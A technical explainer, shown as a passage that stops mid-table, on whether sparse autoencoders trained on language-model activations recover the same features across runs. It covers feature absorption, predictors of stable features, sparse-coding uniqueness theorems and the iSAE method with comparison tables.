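The base64 feature that became three in a wider SAE is an example of feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives another from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, in which one feature is active on words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on words that begin with a capital "L". Both features are easy to interpret. But if one run has these two features and another has a single feature that covers both cases, one-to-one matching leaves one of the first run's features without a proper match.

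Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, with 16,384 features, one feature seems to mean "starts with S", yet it isn't active on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a small component of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model lost much of its ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, ablating that feature no longer had this effect.

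A small synthetic experiment shows how sparsity leads to this. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty on data made from four perpendicular true features in 50 dimensions. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second true feature could occur only with the first, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE's first feature was no longer active on inputs that contained the second true feature. The direction of the SAE's second feature became the sum of both true ones. As with the point (3, 3) and the diagonal, one active feature can then represent an input that contains both true features. This lowers the L1 norm of the SAE's activations from 2 to 1.41 without any loss in reconstruction.

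This shows why absorption happens, but not that it makes runs differ. The absorbed solution has the lower loss, so every well-trained run should find it, and all of them would contain the same mistake. Seeds could still matter if an SAE has too few features to give every word that begins with S its own, because the words that get one might vary between runs. Song and colleagues name splitting and absorption as possible sources of inconsistency but don't isolate either, and Chanin and colleagues' main experiments compare widths and sparsities, not seeds.

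Some evidence also suggests that absorption is not the main cause. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with fewer active features, but TopK SAEs on GPT-2 were most repeatable when they had few active features. If absorption caused most of the disagreement, we would expect SAEs with few active features to be less repeatable.

Comparing decoder directions may not reveal a difference in absorption between runs. In the synthetic experiment, the absorbed and correct directions of the second feature have a cosine of 0.71, barely enough for a match. In the Gemma SAE, the cosine between the "short" feature and the "starts with S" feature is only 0.12, so removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature would hardly change its direction. Two runs could therefore have almost the same directions even if the "starts with S" feature activates on "short" in only one of them.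 Differences in absorption should show up more clearly in the codes than in the dictionaries.

### Crowded features

If the causes of instability leave traces in a single dictionary, it should be possible to predict which features will return without training a second SAE. *Neighbor Crowding* tested this on Pythia-70m with six statistics, which it combined in a logistic regression, a simple weighted score. One of them, neighbour crowding, is the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The paper reports the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results are for k = 64 after a billion training tokens:

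| Statistic | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Increase in error when the feature is removed | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean strength when active | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Length of the feature's encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.865 |

The classifier reaches 0.869 with all six together and does no worse without activation frequency. Frequency therefore looks less important than in the synthetic experiments, but the test includes only features that were active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. On Pythia-160M, agreement fell most among features below that level, so the test leaves out the range where frequency probably matters most. It also leaves out features that returned in only one of the two other runs, which makes the classification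 easier.

The same classifier works on larger models. Trained on Pythia-70m, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160m, where a classifier trained on that model's own features scored 0.852. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's own features, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. Someone with a single SAE could therefore flag doubtful features with little compute. A classifier from early in training scored lower, at 0.697, when applied to a fully trained SAE.

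Features with close neighbours are more likely to reappear across training runs. The researchers had expected the opposite, that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would allow different choices. Theorems about sparse dictionaries also generally require directions that don't overlap too much. The result fits poorly with the idea of shared regions too, since runs should most easily swap directions where many similar ones lie close together.

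The matches between runs seem to be genuine, at least in what the features respond to. Crowded features might have seemed to return only because a dense region is more likely to contain a feature within 46 degrees, so the researchers compared the tokens on which matched features were active. At k = 64, the median correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was higher among the most crowded features (0.95) than among the most isolated (0.87).

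The result doesn't strictly contradict the theorems, which concern the true directions and give conditions under which a whole dictionary is recoverable. Crowding compares features within one learned dictionary, and a dictionary can satisfy such a condition while some of its features are more crowded than others. Still, in these SAEs, using separation to identify trustworthy features would have selected the wrong ones.

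The researchers suggest that crowded regions correspond to important concepts that every run must represent in detail, and that isolated features may be left over from the random start. The geometry of random directions supports the second idea. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its ten nearest neighbours is only about 0.15. A feature that has barely moved from its starting direction would therefore look isolated, and it would have no counterpart in a run that started from different random directions.

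The six statistics predicted stability even better early in training, when many features should still be near their starting directions. The AUROC was 0.937 after 50 million tokens, when only 15% of the labelled features were stable, and had fallen to 0.869 by a billion tokens, when 76% were stable. Measuring how far each feature moves during training would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the isolated features that don't reappear in other runs should be the ones that moved least.

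## When is a sparse dictionary provably unique?

Several theorems from older research on sparse coding give the conditions under which data determine a dictionary. The theory starts with an easier problem, in which the dictionary is known and only the code is unknown.

### Spark and unique codes

In the plane, the point (3, 1) had two codes with two active features each, because the dictionary contained both axes and the diagonal between them. These three directions are linearly dependent, meaning one is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Any two of the three directions are independent, so the spark here is 3.

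Song and colleagues start from a condition they credit to Donoho and Elad (2003). If the spark of a fixed dictionary A is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active features each. Suppose there were two such codes, z and z′. Then Az = Az′, so A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. The corresponding columns of A would be linearly dependent, but a spark above 2k means that no set of 2k or fewer columns is dependent.

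The converse also holds. If 2k or fewer columns are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for one activation. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, so they meet the condition for k = 1, which requires a spark above 2, but not for k = 2, which requires a spark above 4.

Any d + 1 directions in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random directions reach this maximum with probability 1. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a spark of 769 would make codes unique for k up to 384, far above the 40 active features that Nelson and colleagues use. But a single dependent set of fewer than d + 1 columns lowers the spark. A dictionary of 4,096 features contains more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80, too many to check one by one. An exact duplicate, or a feature that points exactly opposite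 to another, reduces the spark to 2. Requiring positive strengths doesn't restore uniqueness for opposite features, because 3v is also 5v + 2(−v).

### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to learn the dictionary too. For this problem, Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that Hillar and Sommer published in 2015. For any width n and sparsity k, there is a set of

k · C(n, k)²

codes, each with at most k active features, that is rich enough to determine the dictionary. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. Suppose that a dictionary A with spark above 2k turns these codes into activations. If another dictionary A′ with spark above 2k reproduces all of these activations exactly, again with at most k active features each, then A′ = APD. The two dictionaries differ only in order and scale, and so do the codes.

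The size of the set comes from a counting argument. Suppose each of the C(n, k) possible supports has k · C(n, k) codes. The activations from one support of A all lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Under A′, each of them has one of only C(n, k) supports, so at least k of them must share a support. If the codes are varied enough, those k activations span the whole subspace, so that shared support of A′ spans the same subspace as the support of A. This holds for every support of A. When two supports share exactly one feature, their subspaces meet only in the line of that feature, so A′ must also contain a feature along that line.

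For n = 16 and k = 3 there are 560 supports, so the theorem's bound is 3 × 560², or 940,800 codes. Song and colleagues' synthetic test had these dimensions but only 50,000 activations, about 5% of that number, and the TopK SAE still recovered the true dictionary with a GT-MCC of 0.97. The bound is sufficient but not necessary because it covers the worst case, in which A′ scatters the activations from one subspace over as many supports as possible. Such scattering seems not to have occurred in the test, which had about 89 activations per support, compared with 1,680 in the counting argument.

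For n = 4,096 and k = 40, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁹⁴ codes. No training set will ever be near that size, so the count doesn't indicate how much data a real SAE needs. Even that many codes would not guarantee uniqueness, because the theorem states only that some set of this size is suitable, not that every such set is.

The theorem doesn't predict the ReLU SAE's low score of 0.63 in the same test, because it assumes that every code has at most k active features, which an L1 penalty doesn't enforce. Song and colleagues write that other SAE designs would need new proof techniques. During training, the ReLU SAE's score peaked at 0.72 and then fell, which suggests that minimising its loss led away from the true dictionary, at least with the settings they used.

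### The round-trip condition

To apply the theorem to a TopK SAE, Song and colleagues need three things. Each code must have at most k active features, which the design ensures. The reconstruction error must be near zero on data that include the theorem's set of codes. And the encoder E must approximately undo the decoder, so that

E(Az) = z

for every code z with at most k active features. They call this the round-trip property, and in its exact form it implies a spark above 2k. If Az = Az′, the encoder receives the same input both times and must return the same code, so z = z′.

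An ordinary SAE can't have the exact round-trip property if k is at least 2 and it has more features than dimensions. The proof is not in Song and colleagues' paper, but it is short. Before the selection step, the encoder computes Wx + c, where c is a fixed offset. The selection step keeps k of these values and sets the rest to zero. Take a code z with exactly k active features. The encoder returns z only if it selects the right features and, for each active feature i,

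(WAz + c)ᵢ = zᵢ.

This must hold whatever the strengths on that support are, so cᵢ must be 0, the entry of WA in row i and column i must be 1, and the entry in row i and column j must be 0 for every other active feature j. If k is at least 2, every pair of features occurs together in some support, so WA must be the n × n identity matrix. But WA has rank at most d, the number of dimensions, while the identity matrix has rank n, so this is impossible when n is greater than d.

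For the three colour arrows at 120 degrees, no single matrix W recovers the correct strengths both for one colour alone and for a pair. If W is the transpose of A, red alone at strength 1 correctly gives 1, but red and green together, each at strength 1, give 0.5 each. Doubling W corrects the pair, but then red alone gives 2. This problem doesn't arise with k = 1, because W doesn't have to recover pairs. The transpose of A then has the round-trip property as long as all columns have length 1 and no two lie on the same line.

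The property can therefore hold only approximately, and the same rank argument limits how closely. A matrix of rank d can't have n entries near 1 on its diagonal without sizeable entries elsewhere. If the supports are random and the strengths are independent with mean zero, the root-mean-square error in the values computed for active features is at least

√(q / (1 + q)) of a typical strength, where q = (k − 1)(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

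This is about 0.20 for 4,096 features, 768 dimensions and k = 40, and about 0.34 for the synthetic test, which has 16 features, 8 dimensions and k = 3. The encoder in that test was therefore off by at least a third of a typical strength, but the SAE still found the dictionary almost perfectly. The test is good evidence that TopK training can recover a dictionary in a small, well-matched case. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because one of the theorem's conditions failed by a wide margin.

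Song and colleagues also prove that an SAE has the round-trip property if its reconstruction error is zero and every code with at most k active features occurs for some training input. By the calculation above, no ordinary TopK SAE with more features than dimensions and k of at least 2 can meet both conditions.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) use the same limit on rank to prove an amortisation gap in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They consider all codes with at most k active features out of n, where k is at least 2, and a dictionary good enough for an ideal method to recover every code from its activation. They also assume that the number of dimensions d is at least k log(n/k) but less than n. Under these conditions, an encoder consisting of one matrix followed by a simple non-linear function has a non-zero amortisation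 gap.

Their illustration has three features, two dimensions and at most two active features. The possible codes lie on the three coordinate planes of a three-dimensional space. The activations are two-dimensional, so they still lie in a single plane after multiplication by W. The non-linear function can't move every point from that plane back to its correct place on the three coordinate planes.

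The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and it covers all sparse codes at once. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover a dictionary for particular kinds of data, or from a starting point close to the solution. A better encoder can narrow the gap. On GPT-2 activations, they found that encoders with more layers gave more interpretable features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

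Training therefore optimizes the dictionary for the codes the encoder can produce, not for the exact codes that the classical theorems assume. This difference alone doesn't make runs disagree, because the loss could still have a single best solution and every run could learn the same imperfect encoder.

### Uniqueness when features almost never coincide

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the SAE's own loss instead of the ideal codes. The paper models each true feature as independently zero with probability S and positive otherwise, and the activation as the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The SAE uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding and has no offsets or sparsity penalty.

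Cui and colleagues prove that if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, an SAE that has learned exactly the true directions minimises the loss. Its codes can still be wrong. In one example, which has the same geometry as the three colour arrows, the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They call a partial loss of strength feature shrinking and a complete loss feature vanishing.

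The encoder causes only part of this error. The three arrows add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from each of the true strengths, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0 without changing the activation. No method could tell from the activation alone which set of strengths is the true one. A search for the sparsest exact code would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The difference between that code and the SAE's 0.3, 0 and 0 is an amortisation gap.

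The main positive result holds in the limit as S approaches 1, where almost every nonzero activation contains just one feature. In this limit, if no two true directions have a positive cosine, an SAE with the true directions minimises the loss and returns the correct codes. If its width also equals the number of true features, this solution is unique up to the order of the features. The limit is in effect the case k = 1, the only one in which the round-trip property is possible for an overcomplete dictionary.

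Language models are far from this limit, even though their values of S would be high. With 4,096 features and 40 active on average, S is 0.99, but an average of one active feature would require about 0.9998. The requirement on cosines is also strict, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have no positive cosines with one another. For 768 dimensions the maximum is 1,536, fewer than half of the 4,096 features in Nelson and colleagues' SAEs. Cui and colleagues' own synthetic test has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could meet the requirement. Each SAE feature in that test responded to fewer true features as S rose, which agrees with the theorem, although the data don't meet its conditions.

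For features that are less sparse, Cui and colleagues propose changing the loss. An SAE minimises the error in the activation, but the error in the code is what matters. If r is the error in the code and T is the matrix of true directions, then for the solution above the two losses differ by rᵀ(TᵀT − I)r, which depends on how much the directions overlap. Their reweighted SAE gives less weight to the error in entries of the activation where many features overlap. Since nobody knows the true overlaps, they use variance as a stand-in and give more weight to entries with higher variance.

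On synthetic data with less sparse features, reweighting reduced the error in the codes and left the reconstruction about as good as before. In tests on all twelve layers of Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 24,576 features and k = 32, it also improved how accurately a language model's explanations of the features predicted their activity, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This gain is not evidence that reweighting makes features more identifiable, because explanation scores don't measure agreement between runs, and Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on models with random weights can also score well.

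### Restricted isometry

Spark does not measure how close features are to being linearly dependent, which matters for any SAE with reconstruction error. Two features one degree apart are linearly independent, so the pair does not lower the spark. But adding 1 to one feature's strength and subtracting 1 from the other's changes the activation by a vector of length only 0.017, so a tiny reconstruction error could hide a large change in the code.

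The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. A dictionary A has it at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, so the activation is about as long as its code. To compare two codes with k active features each, the inequality must hold for their difference, which can have 2k non-zero entries. If both codes reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, and the codes are therefore at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. For δ = 0.5 this is about 2.8ε. For a dictionary with two features one degree apart, δ is at least 0.9998 and the bound is at least 160ε. Any δ below 1 at this level also implies a spark above 2k.

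Checking the property directly means checking every set of 2k features. Nelson and colleagues instead consider only combinations that occur. They draw two codes independently from the codes the SAE assigns to real data and combine their supports. Their approximate restricted isometry property requires the inequality to hold for all codes on that combined support, for almost every such pair. This restricts the guarantee to activations from the same distribution, so it may not hold for very different text.

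The approximate version is also easier to measure. Let A_S be the matrix formed by the columns of A in a combined support S. The property holds at level δ if all eigenvalues of A_SᵀA_S lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Nelson and colleagues report the average squared distance of these eigenvalues from 1. For columns of length 1, this equals the sum of a feature's squared cosines with the other features in S, averaged over the features in S. It is zero if the features in S are all perpendicular to each other. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) uses this quantity as a training penalty.

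### A stable dictionary with ambiguous codes

Nelson and colleagues prove one negative and one positive theorem. The negative theorem supports their claim that a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most k active features has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs.

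In the construction, the first k features are perpendicular axes. Two more features lie in the plane of the last two axes, each tilted from one axis toward the other. All remaining features lie in the space spanned by the first k. With k = 2, for example, the dictionary could contain (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (3, 3) is then the sum of 3 times each axis, or of about 2.24 times each tilted feature. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly, each with two active features.

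This proves that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. The construction confines every feature to a k-dimensional subspace. For an SAE with k = 40 on Pythia-160M, all 4,096 features would have to lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space, and the SAE could reconstruct the activations well only if they also lay in that subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features of their GPT-2 SAEs spread over several hundred dimensions. The proof also allows the rival encoder to be any continuous function, including one that an SAE could not implement. According to the paper's abstract, the theory shows that different training runs are likely to disagree, but the theorem does not establish how likely disagreement is.

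Ambiguity on a smaller scale is more plausible. If a few active features were nearly linearly dependent, the codes would be ambiguous wherever those features occurred, even if the rest of the dictionary had no such dependence. The shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues describe are one place to look for such features.

### Near-uniqueness from the supports that occur

The positive theorem compares two SAEs with the same width and sparsity, trained on the same data. It makes five assumptions about both of them:

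| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | The approximate restricted isometry property holds at some δ below 1 |
| Richness | For every feature, two supports occur that have only this feature in common |
| Small error | The reconstruction error never exceeds a small length ε |
| Diversity | On each support, the strengths fill a region with positive volume in k dimensions |
| Boundedness | No activation is longer than some length B |

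Under these assumptions, some reordering π with sign changes sᵢ aligns the dictionaries and the codes at the same time. For every feature i, and with Π as the matrix that applies the same reordering to the codes,

‖aᵢ − sᵢa′_π(i)‖ ≤ 2ρ

‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ).

ρ is proportional to ε/ζ, where ζ measures how diverse the strengths are, and ρ grows as δ approaches 1. Both bounds shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, so this result, unlike the spark theorem, allows some error.

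The proof works like the counting argument above. Each support spans a subspace of activations. If k sufficiently different activations share one support in the first SAE and one in the second, the two subspaces must be nearly parallel. If two subspaces of the first SAE share only feature i, conditioning keeps them well apart except along that feature's direction. The matching subspaces in the second SAE must then also share exactly one feature, which points in almost the same direction as feature i. The rest of the proof shows that this matching is one-to-one and also aligns the codes.

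The published proof originally had a gap at the first of these steps. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They found that the diversity assumption was too weak. It required k sufficiently different codes on each support of one SAE, but the second SAE could spread those k activations over several supports, so they wouldn't determine any one of its patches. The corrected assumption instead requires a whole region of strengths. The second SAE has only finitely many supports, so at least one of them must cover a substantial part of the region, and that part contains k suitable codes.

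The Lean proof also shows that two further assumptions in the paper are unnecessary: that each code is the best possible for its support, and that any two features also occur in supports with nothing in common. Lean did not check the step from the corrected assumption to the k suitable codes, which has only a conventional proof. The Lean version also leaves out the probabilities, and assumes the bounds for particular activations instead of deriving them for almost all activations from a distribution.

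### Which assumptions do real activations meet?

A TopK SAE meets the limit on active features by design, and activations are bounded in practice. The dictionary's spark probably exceeds 2k as well, because exact linear dependencies among a few dozen trained directions are very unlikely. The other assumptions are much more doubtful.

The reconstruction error of actual SAEs is far too large for the theorem to apply. Nelson and colleagues scale activations to length 1, and their TopK SAE for Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of length 0.41. The lowest error of any SAE they trained on this model corresponds to a length of 0.38. For k = 40, their theorem allows an error of at most about 0.007, even if all the features in any combined support are perpendicular and the codes are as diverse as possible. Their proof only guarantees a ζ of the order of 10⁻³¹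 at best for k = 40, which reduces the permitted error in proportion. The theorem shows that agreement becomes exact as the error approaches zero, but we can't use it to predict how much two actual SAEs will agree.

Trained dictionaries may not be conditioned well enough for the theorem to apply. Nelson and colleagues write that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy the approximate property, but they report only an average, and the theorem depends on the worst case. Their TopK SAE for Pythia-160M scores 0.183, whereas 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, with eigenvalues from roughly 0.46 to 1.75 and therefore a δ of about 0.75. The trained dictionary's higher score suggests a larger δ, possibly above 1, where the theorem no longer applies. The score may be pessimistic, though, because they estimate it on sets of features chosen to overlap strongly.

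Trained dictionaries commonly contain near-opposite features, which pose a more specific problem. If two features with a cosine similarity of −0.95 are active on different inputs, some combined support contains both, so δ is at least 0.95.

Nelson and colleagues consider failures of the diversity assumption pathological. The assumption fails, for example, when an SAE uses k features for activations that vary in fewer than k independent ways. This may not be unusual for a TopK SAE, which uses k features on every token, including simple ones that need fewer. Where activations follow a curve, as they do for the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, a concept can also involve several features but vary in only one way. The assumption may still hold because other things vary from token to token, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

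Richness fails for dead features, which appear in no support. It also fails if one feature is active only when another is, a hierarchy that is common among natural concepts. For example, if the feature for "short" is active only when the feature for "starts with S" is, every support that contains the first also contains the second, so no two supports can have only "short" in common.

An SAE can avoid this difficulty by learning the wrong features. For example, if the feature for "short" absorbs "starts with S", the two are no longer active together, and the richness assumption can hold again. The assumption applies to the codes the SAE produces, not the true codes, so the theorem would then guarantee that every run makes the same mistake. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that an SAE that meets their conditions has recovered the true features.

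## What does the identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) change?

The near-uniqueness theorem requires a very low reconstruction error and little overlap among active features. An ordinary TopK SAE has far too high an error, and its active features may overlap too much. Nelson and colleagues therefore designed the iSAE, which allows negative strengths and penalises overlap among features that are active together. In a second version, iSAE-ME (for "multistep encoding"), the encoder also refines its code in five steps.

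### Strengths of either sign

A TopK SAE has only positive strengths, so a concept with two poles needs two features that point in nearly opposite directions. Such pairs come close to violating restricted isometry. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) proposed AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the encoder computes 3, 1, −0.5 and −5 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. In one of their SAEs, a single feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

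The rule can be derived from sparse coding. The derivation starts with a code of zeros and takes one gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error. This gives Aᵀ(x − b), the projection of the activation (minus the offset) on every feature. The second step moves to the nearest code that the sparsity constraint permits. This step is TopK if the constraint permits up to k positive strengths, and AbsTopK if it permits up to k strengths of any sign. Replacing Aᵀ with a learned matrix W gives the encoder of an SAE. Classical sparse coding also permits negative strengths, so AbsTopK brings the SAE closer to what the theorems assume. It also justifies ignoring sign when matching features between runs.

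But negative entries can also be interference. With the three colour arrows, red alone gives projections of −0.5 on green and blue. TopK with k = 2 discards both and reconstructs red exactly, while AbsTopK keeps one of them, which produces a squared error of 0.25. Whether negative strengths help should therefore depend on how many of a model's concepts have two poles.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B reconstructed activations better with AbsTopK than with TopK or JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. The SAEs had 16 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. The experiments didn't compare SAEs trained with different seeds.

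### A penalty on overlapping features

Features can overlap without being opposites. Let S be a set of features, A_S the matrix of their directions, and G = A_SᵀA_S their Gram matrix, which lists the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is the measure of approximate restricted isometry described above, the average squared distance of G's eigenvalues λ from 1:

(1/|S|) Σ(λᵢ − 1)² = (1/|S|) Σλᵢ² − (2/|S|) Σλᵢ + 1 = tr(G²)/|S| − 1

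The last step uses the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry of G is 1, so Σλᵢ = |S|, and Σλᵢ² is the trace of G².

For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, both diagonal entries of G² are 1 + c², so the penalty is c². It is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 0.64 if their cosine is 0.8. At a cosine of 0.8, the eigenvalues of G are 1.8 and 0.2, both 0.8 away from 1. A cosine of −0.8 also gives a penalty of 0.64, so the penalty discourages near-opposite features too.

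During training, Nelson and colleagues estimate the trace with a random vector r, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, ‖Gr‖² equals tr(G²). They use Gaussian entries, but random signs simplify the arithmetic here. For the cosine of 0.8, r = (1, 1) gives Gr = (1.8, 1.8) and ‖Gr‖²/2 = 3.24, while r = (1, −1) gives 0.04. The average is 1.64, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.64. The estimate needs only one weighted sum of the directions and the projection of that sum onto each of them. For 80 features in 768 dimensions, this takes about 123,000 multiplications, compared with about 4.9 million to compute every entry of G.

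The theorem concerns the combined supports of two independent codes, but there are far too many pairs of inputs to check, so Nelson and colleagues use one input at a time. They take the 2k features with the largest absolute values before the encoder sets any to zero. These are the k active features and the k that came closest to being active. Because the encoder is nearly linear, the k inactive features tend to point in similar directions to the active ones, so the penalty acts on the sets most likely to cause ambiguity. But those inactive features may not form the support of any code that occurs, so a low penalty doesn't prove that the theorem's condition holds.

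### Refining the code

Overlap between features also causes errors in a one-pass encoder. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and both are active at strength 1. The projection on each is then 1.6 rather than 1, because each picks up 0.6 from the other. An encoder can learn to correct for one such pair, but by the earlier rank argument it can't do so for every set of features at once.

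Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed a remedy for sparse coding in 2010, which was to let a network take several correction steps. In iSAE-ME, each step computes

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Mz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b)), starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0.

The first step is the ordinary AbsTopK encoder. Later steps use the learned matrix M to adjust the strengths to account for the other active features, and can also replace one feature with another. If W were Aᵀ and M were I − AᵀA (where I is the identity matrix), each step would project the unexplained part of the input onto the features and add the results to their strengths. In the example, the two strengths would then go from 0 to 1.6, 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 and 1.08, approaching the correct value of 1. Learned matrices can get close in fewer steps. Nelson and colleagues use five steps and report that 3 to 10 steps give similar results.

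If M is a full matrix, as the formula suggests, it has about 17 million entries at a width of 4,096, compared with about 6 million in the encoder and decoder matrices together. The number of entries in M grows with the square of the width, so an SAE with 65,536 features would need about 4.3 billion for M alone.

### Four models with one training recipe

Nelson and colleagues compare TopK, AbsTopK, iSAE and iSAE-ME. Each model after TopK adds one change to the one before. All four have 4,096 features and k = 40, and all the data have 768 dimensions. The real activations come from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, run on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and from DINOv2, run on image patches from ImageNet.

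Every experiment uses the same training recipe, with an overlap penalty weight of 0.1. The recipe scales the inputs and the feature directions to length 1 and uses the same offset b before the encoder and after the decoder. The offset starts at the geometric median of the data, an average that outliers affect little, and the encoder starts as an approximate inverse of the decoder. An auxiliary loss keeps features from dying (ceasing to activate). The Pythia SAEs train on 512 million tokens without repeating any.

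For each model, the researchers train several SAEs that differ only in the random seed and compare them in pairs. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds or include error bars, so small differences between the models mean little.

The comparison uses PW-MCC for the dictionaries. For the codes, it uses the intersection-over-union (IoU) of the supports and the normalised L2 error. The paper also reports both code measures for orthogonal matching pursuit, which it calls an oracle solver, although this method can miss the best code.

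### Near-perfect agreement on synthetic data

Each synthetic activation is a noiseless sum of 40 features from a known dictionary of 4,096. The true feature directions are independent and random in one data set and drawn from a mixture of Gaussians in the other, where they cluster and overlap more. "Overlap" in the table is the quantity that the penalty reduces.

| Data and model | Squared error | PW-MCC | IoU | Oracle IoU | L2 error | Oracle L2 error | Overlap |
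|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.882 | 0.786 | 0.098 |
| Independent: AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.557 | 0.176 | 0.106 |
| Independent: iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.558 | 0.177 | 0.101 |
| Independent: iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Mixture: TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 0.120 |
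| Mixture: AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.637 | 0.427 | 0.229 |
| Mixture: iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.526 | 0.389 | 0.095 |
| Mixture: iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.230 |

With independent directions, two TopK runs share about 8 of the 40 active features in each code, while two iSAE-ME runs share nearly all of them. Most of the improvement in the dictionary comes from allowing negative strengths. The AbsTopK dictionaries are good enough for the oracle solver to reach an IoU of 0.914, but the SAE's own encoder reaches only 0.487. Refining the code closes that gap, which shows that a one-pass encoder can be the bottleneck.

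*Beyond SAEs* supports this with a different experiment. Its synthetic data had 3,072 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. A TopK SAE recovered the dictionary almost perfectly (0.98), but its feature strengths had a correlation of 0.86 with the true ones. Solving for the strengths again with the dictionary held fixed raised the correlation to 0.95. With about 9,000 true features, the SAE failed to recover the dictionary (0.23), and solving for the strengths again didn't help at all.

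The same experiment shows that the TopK baseline in Nelson and colleagues' test is weaker than it needs to be. The true strengths in their data are Gaussian, so half of them are negative. A TopK SAE would need two features for each true one, 8,192 in all, but theirs has only 4,096. In *Beyond SAEs* all strengths are positive, and TopK does well at a similar size. The rise in IoU from 0.113 to 0.997 is therefore partly due to the TopK SAE having too few features to represent the data. A TopK SAE with twice as many features would have been a fairer baseline.

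The penalty has almost no effect with independent directions, where the overlap is already at the level of random directions. TopK has the lowest overlap of the four models there but by far the worst agreement, so well-separated features do not indicate a reproducible dictionary. In the mixture data, the penalty raises the IoU of the SAE's own codes from 0.393 to 0.497 and that of the oracle's codes from 0.675 to 0.706. The paper's text describes a marginal gain for the oracle and none for the SAE, but its table shows a larger gain for the SAE.

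The mixture data also suggest that the penalty can move the learned dictionary away from the true one, since a dictionary with little overlap can't be right if the true features overlap. The iSAE-ME runs agree with each other most and reconstruct best, so they have probably come closest to the true dictionary, yet their overlap is 0.230, more than twice that of iSAE.

### Mixed results on real activations

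| Activations and model | Squared error | PW-MCC | IoU | Oracle IoU | L2 error | Oracle L2 error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 0.530 | 0.183 |
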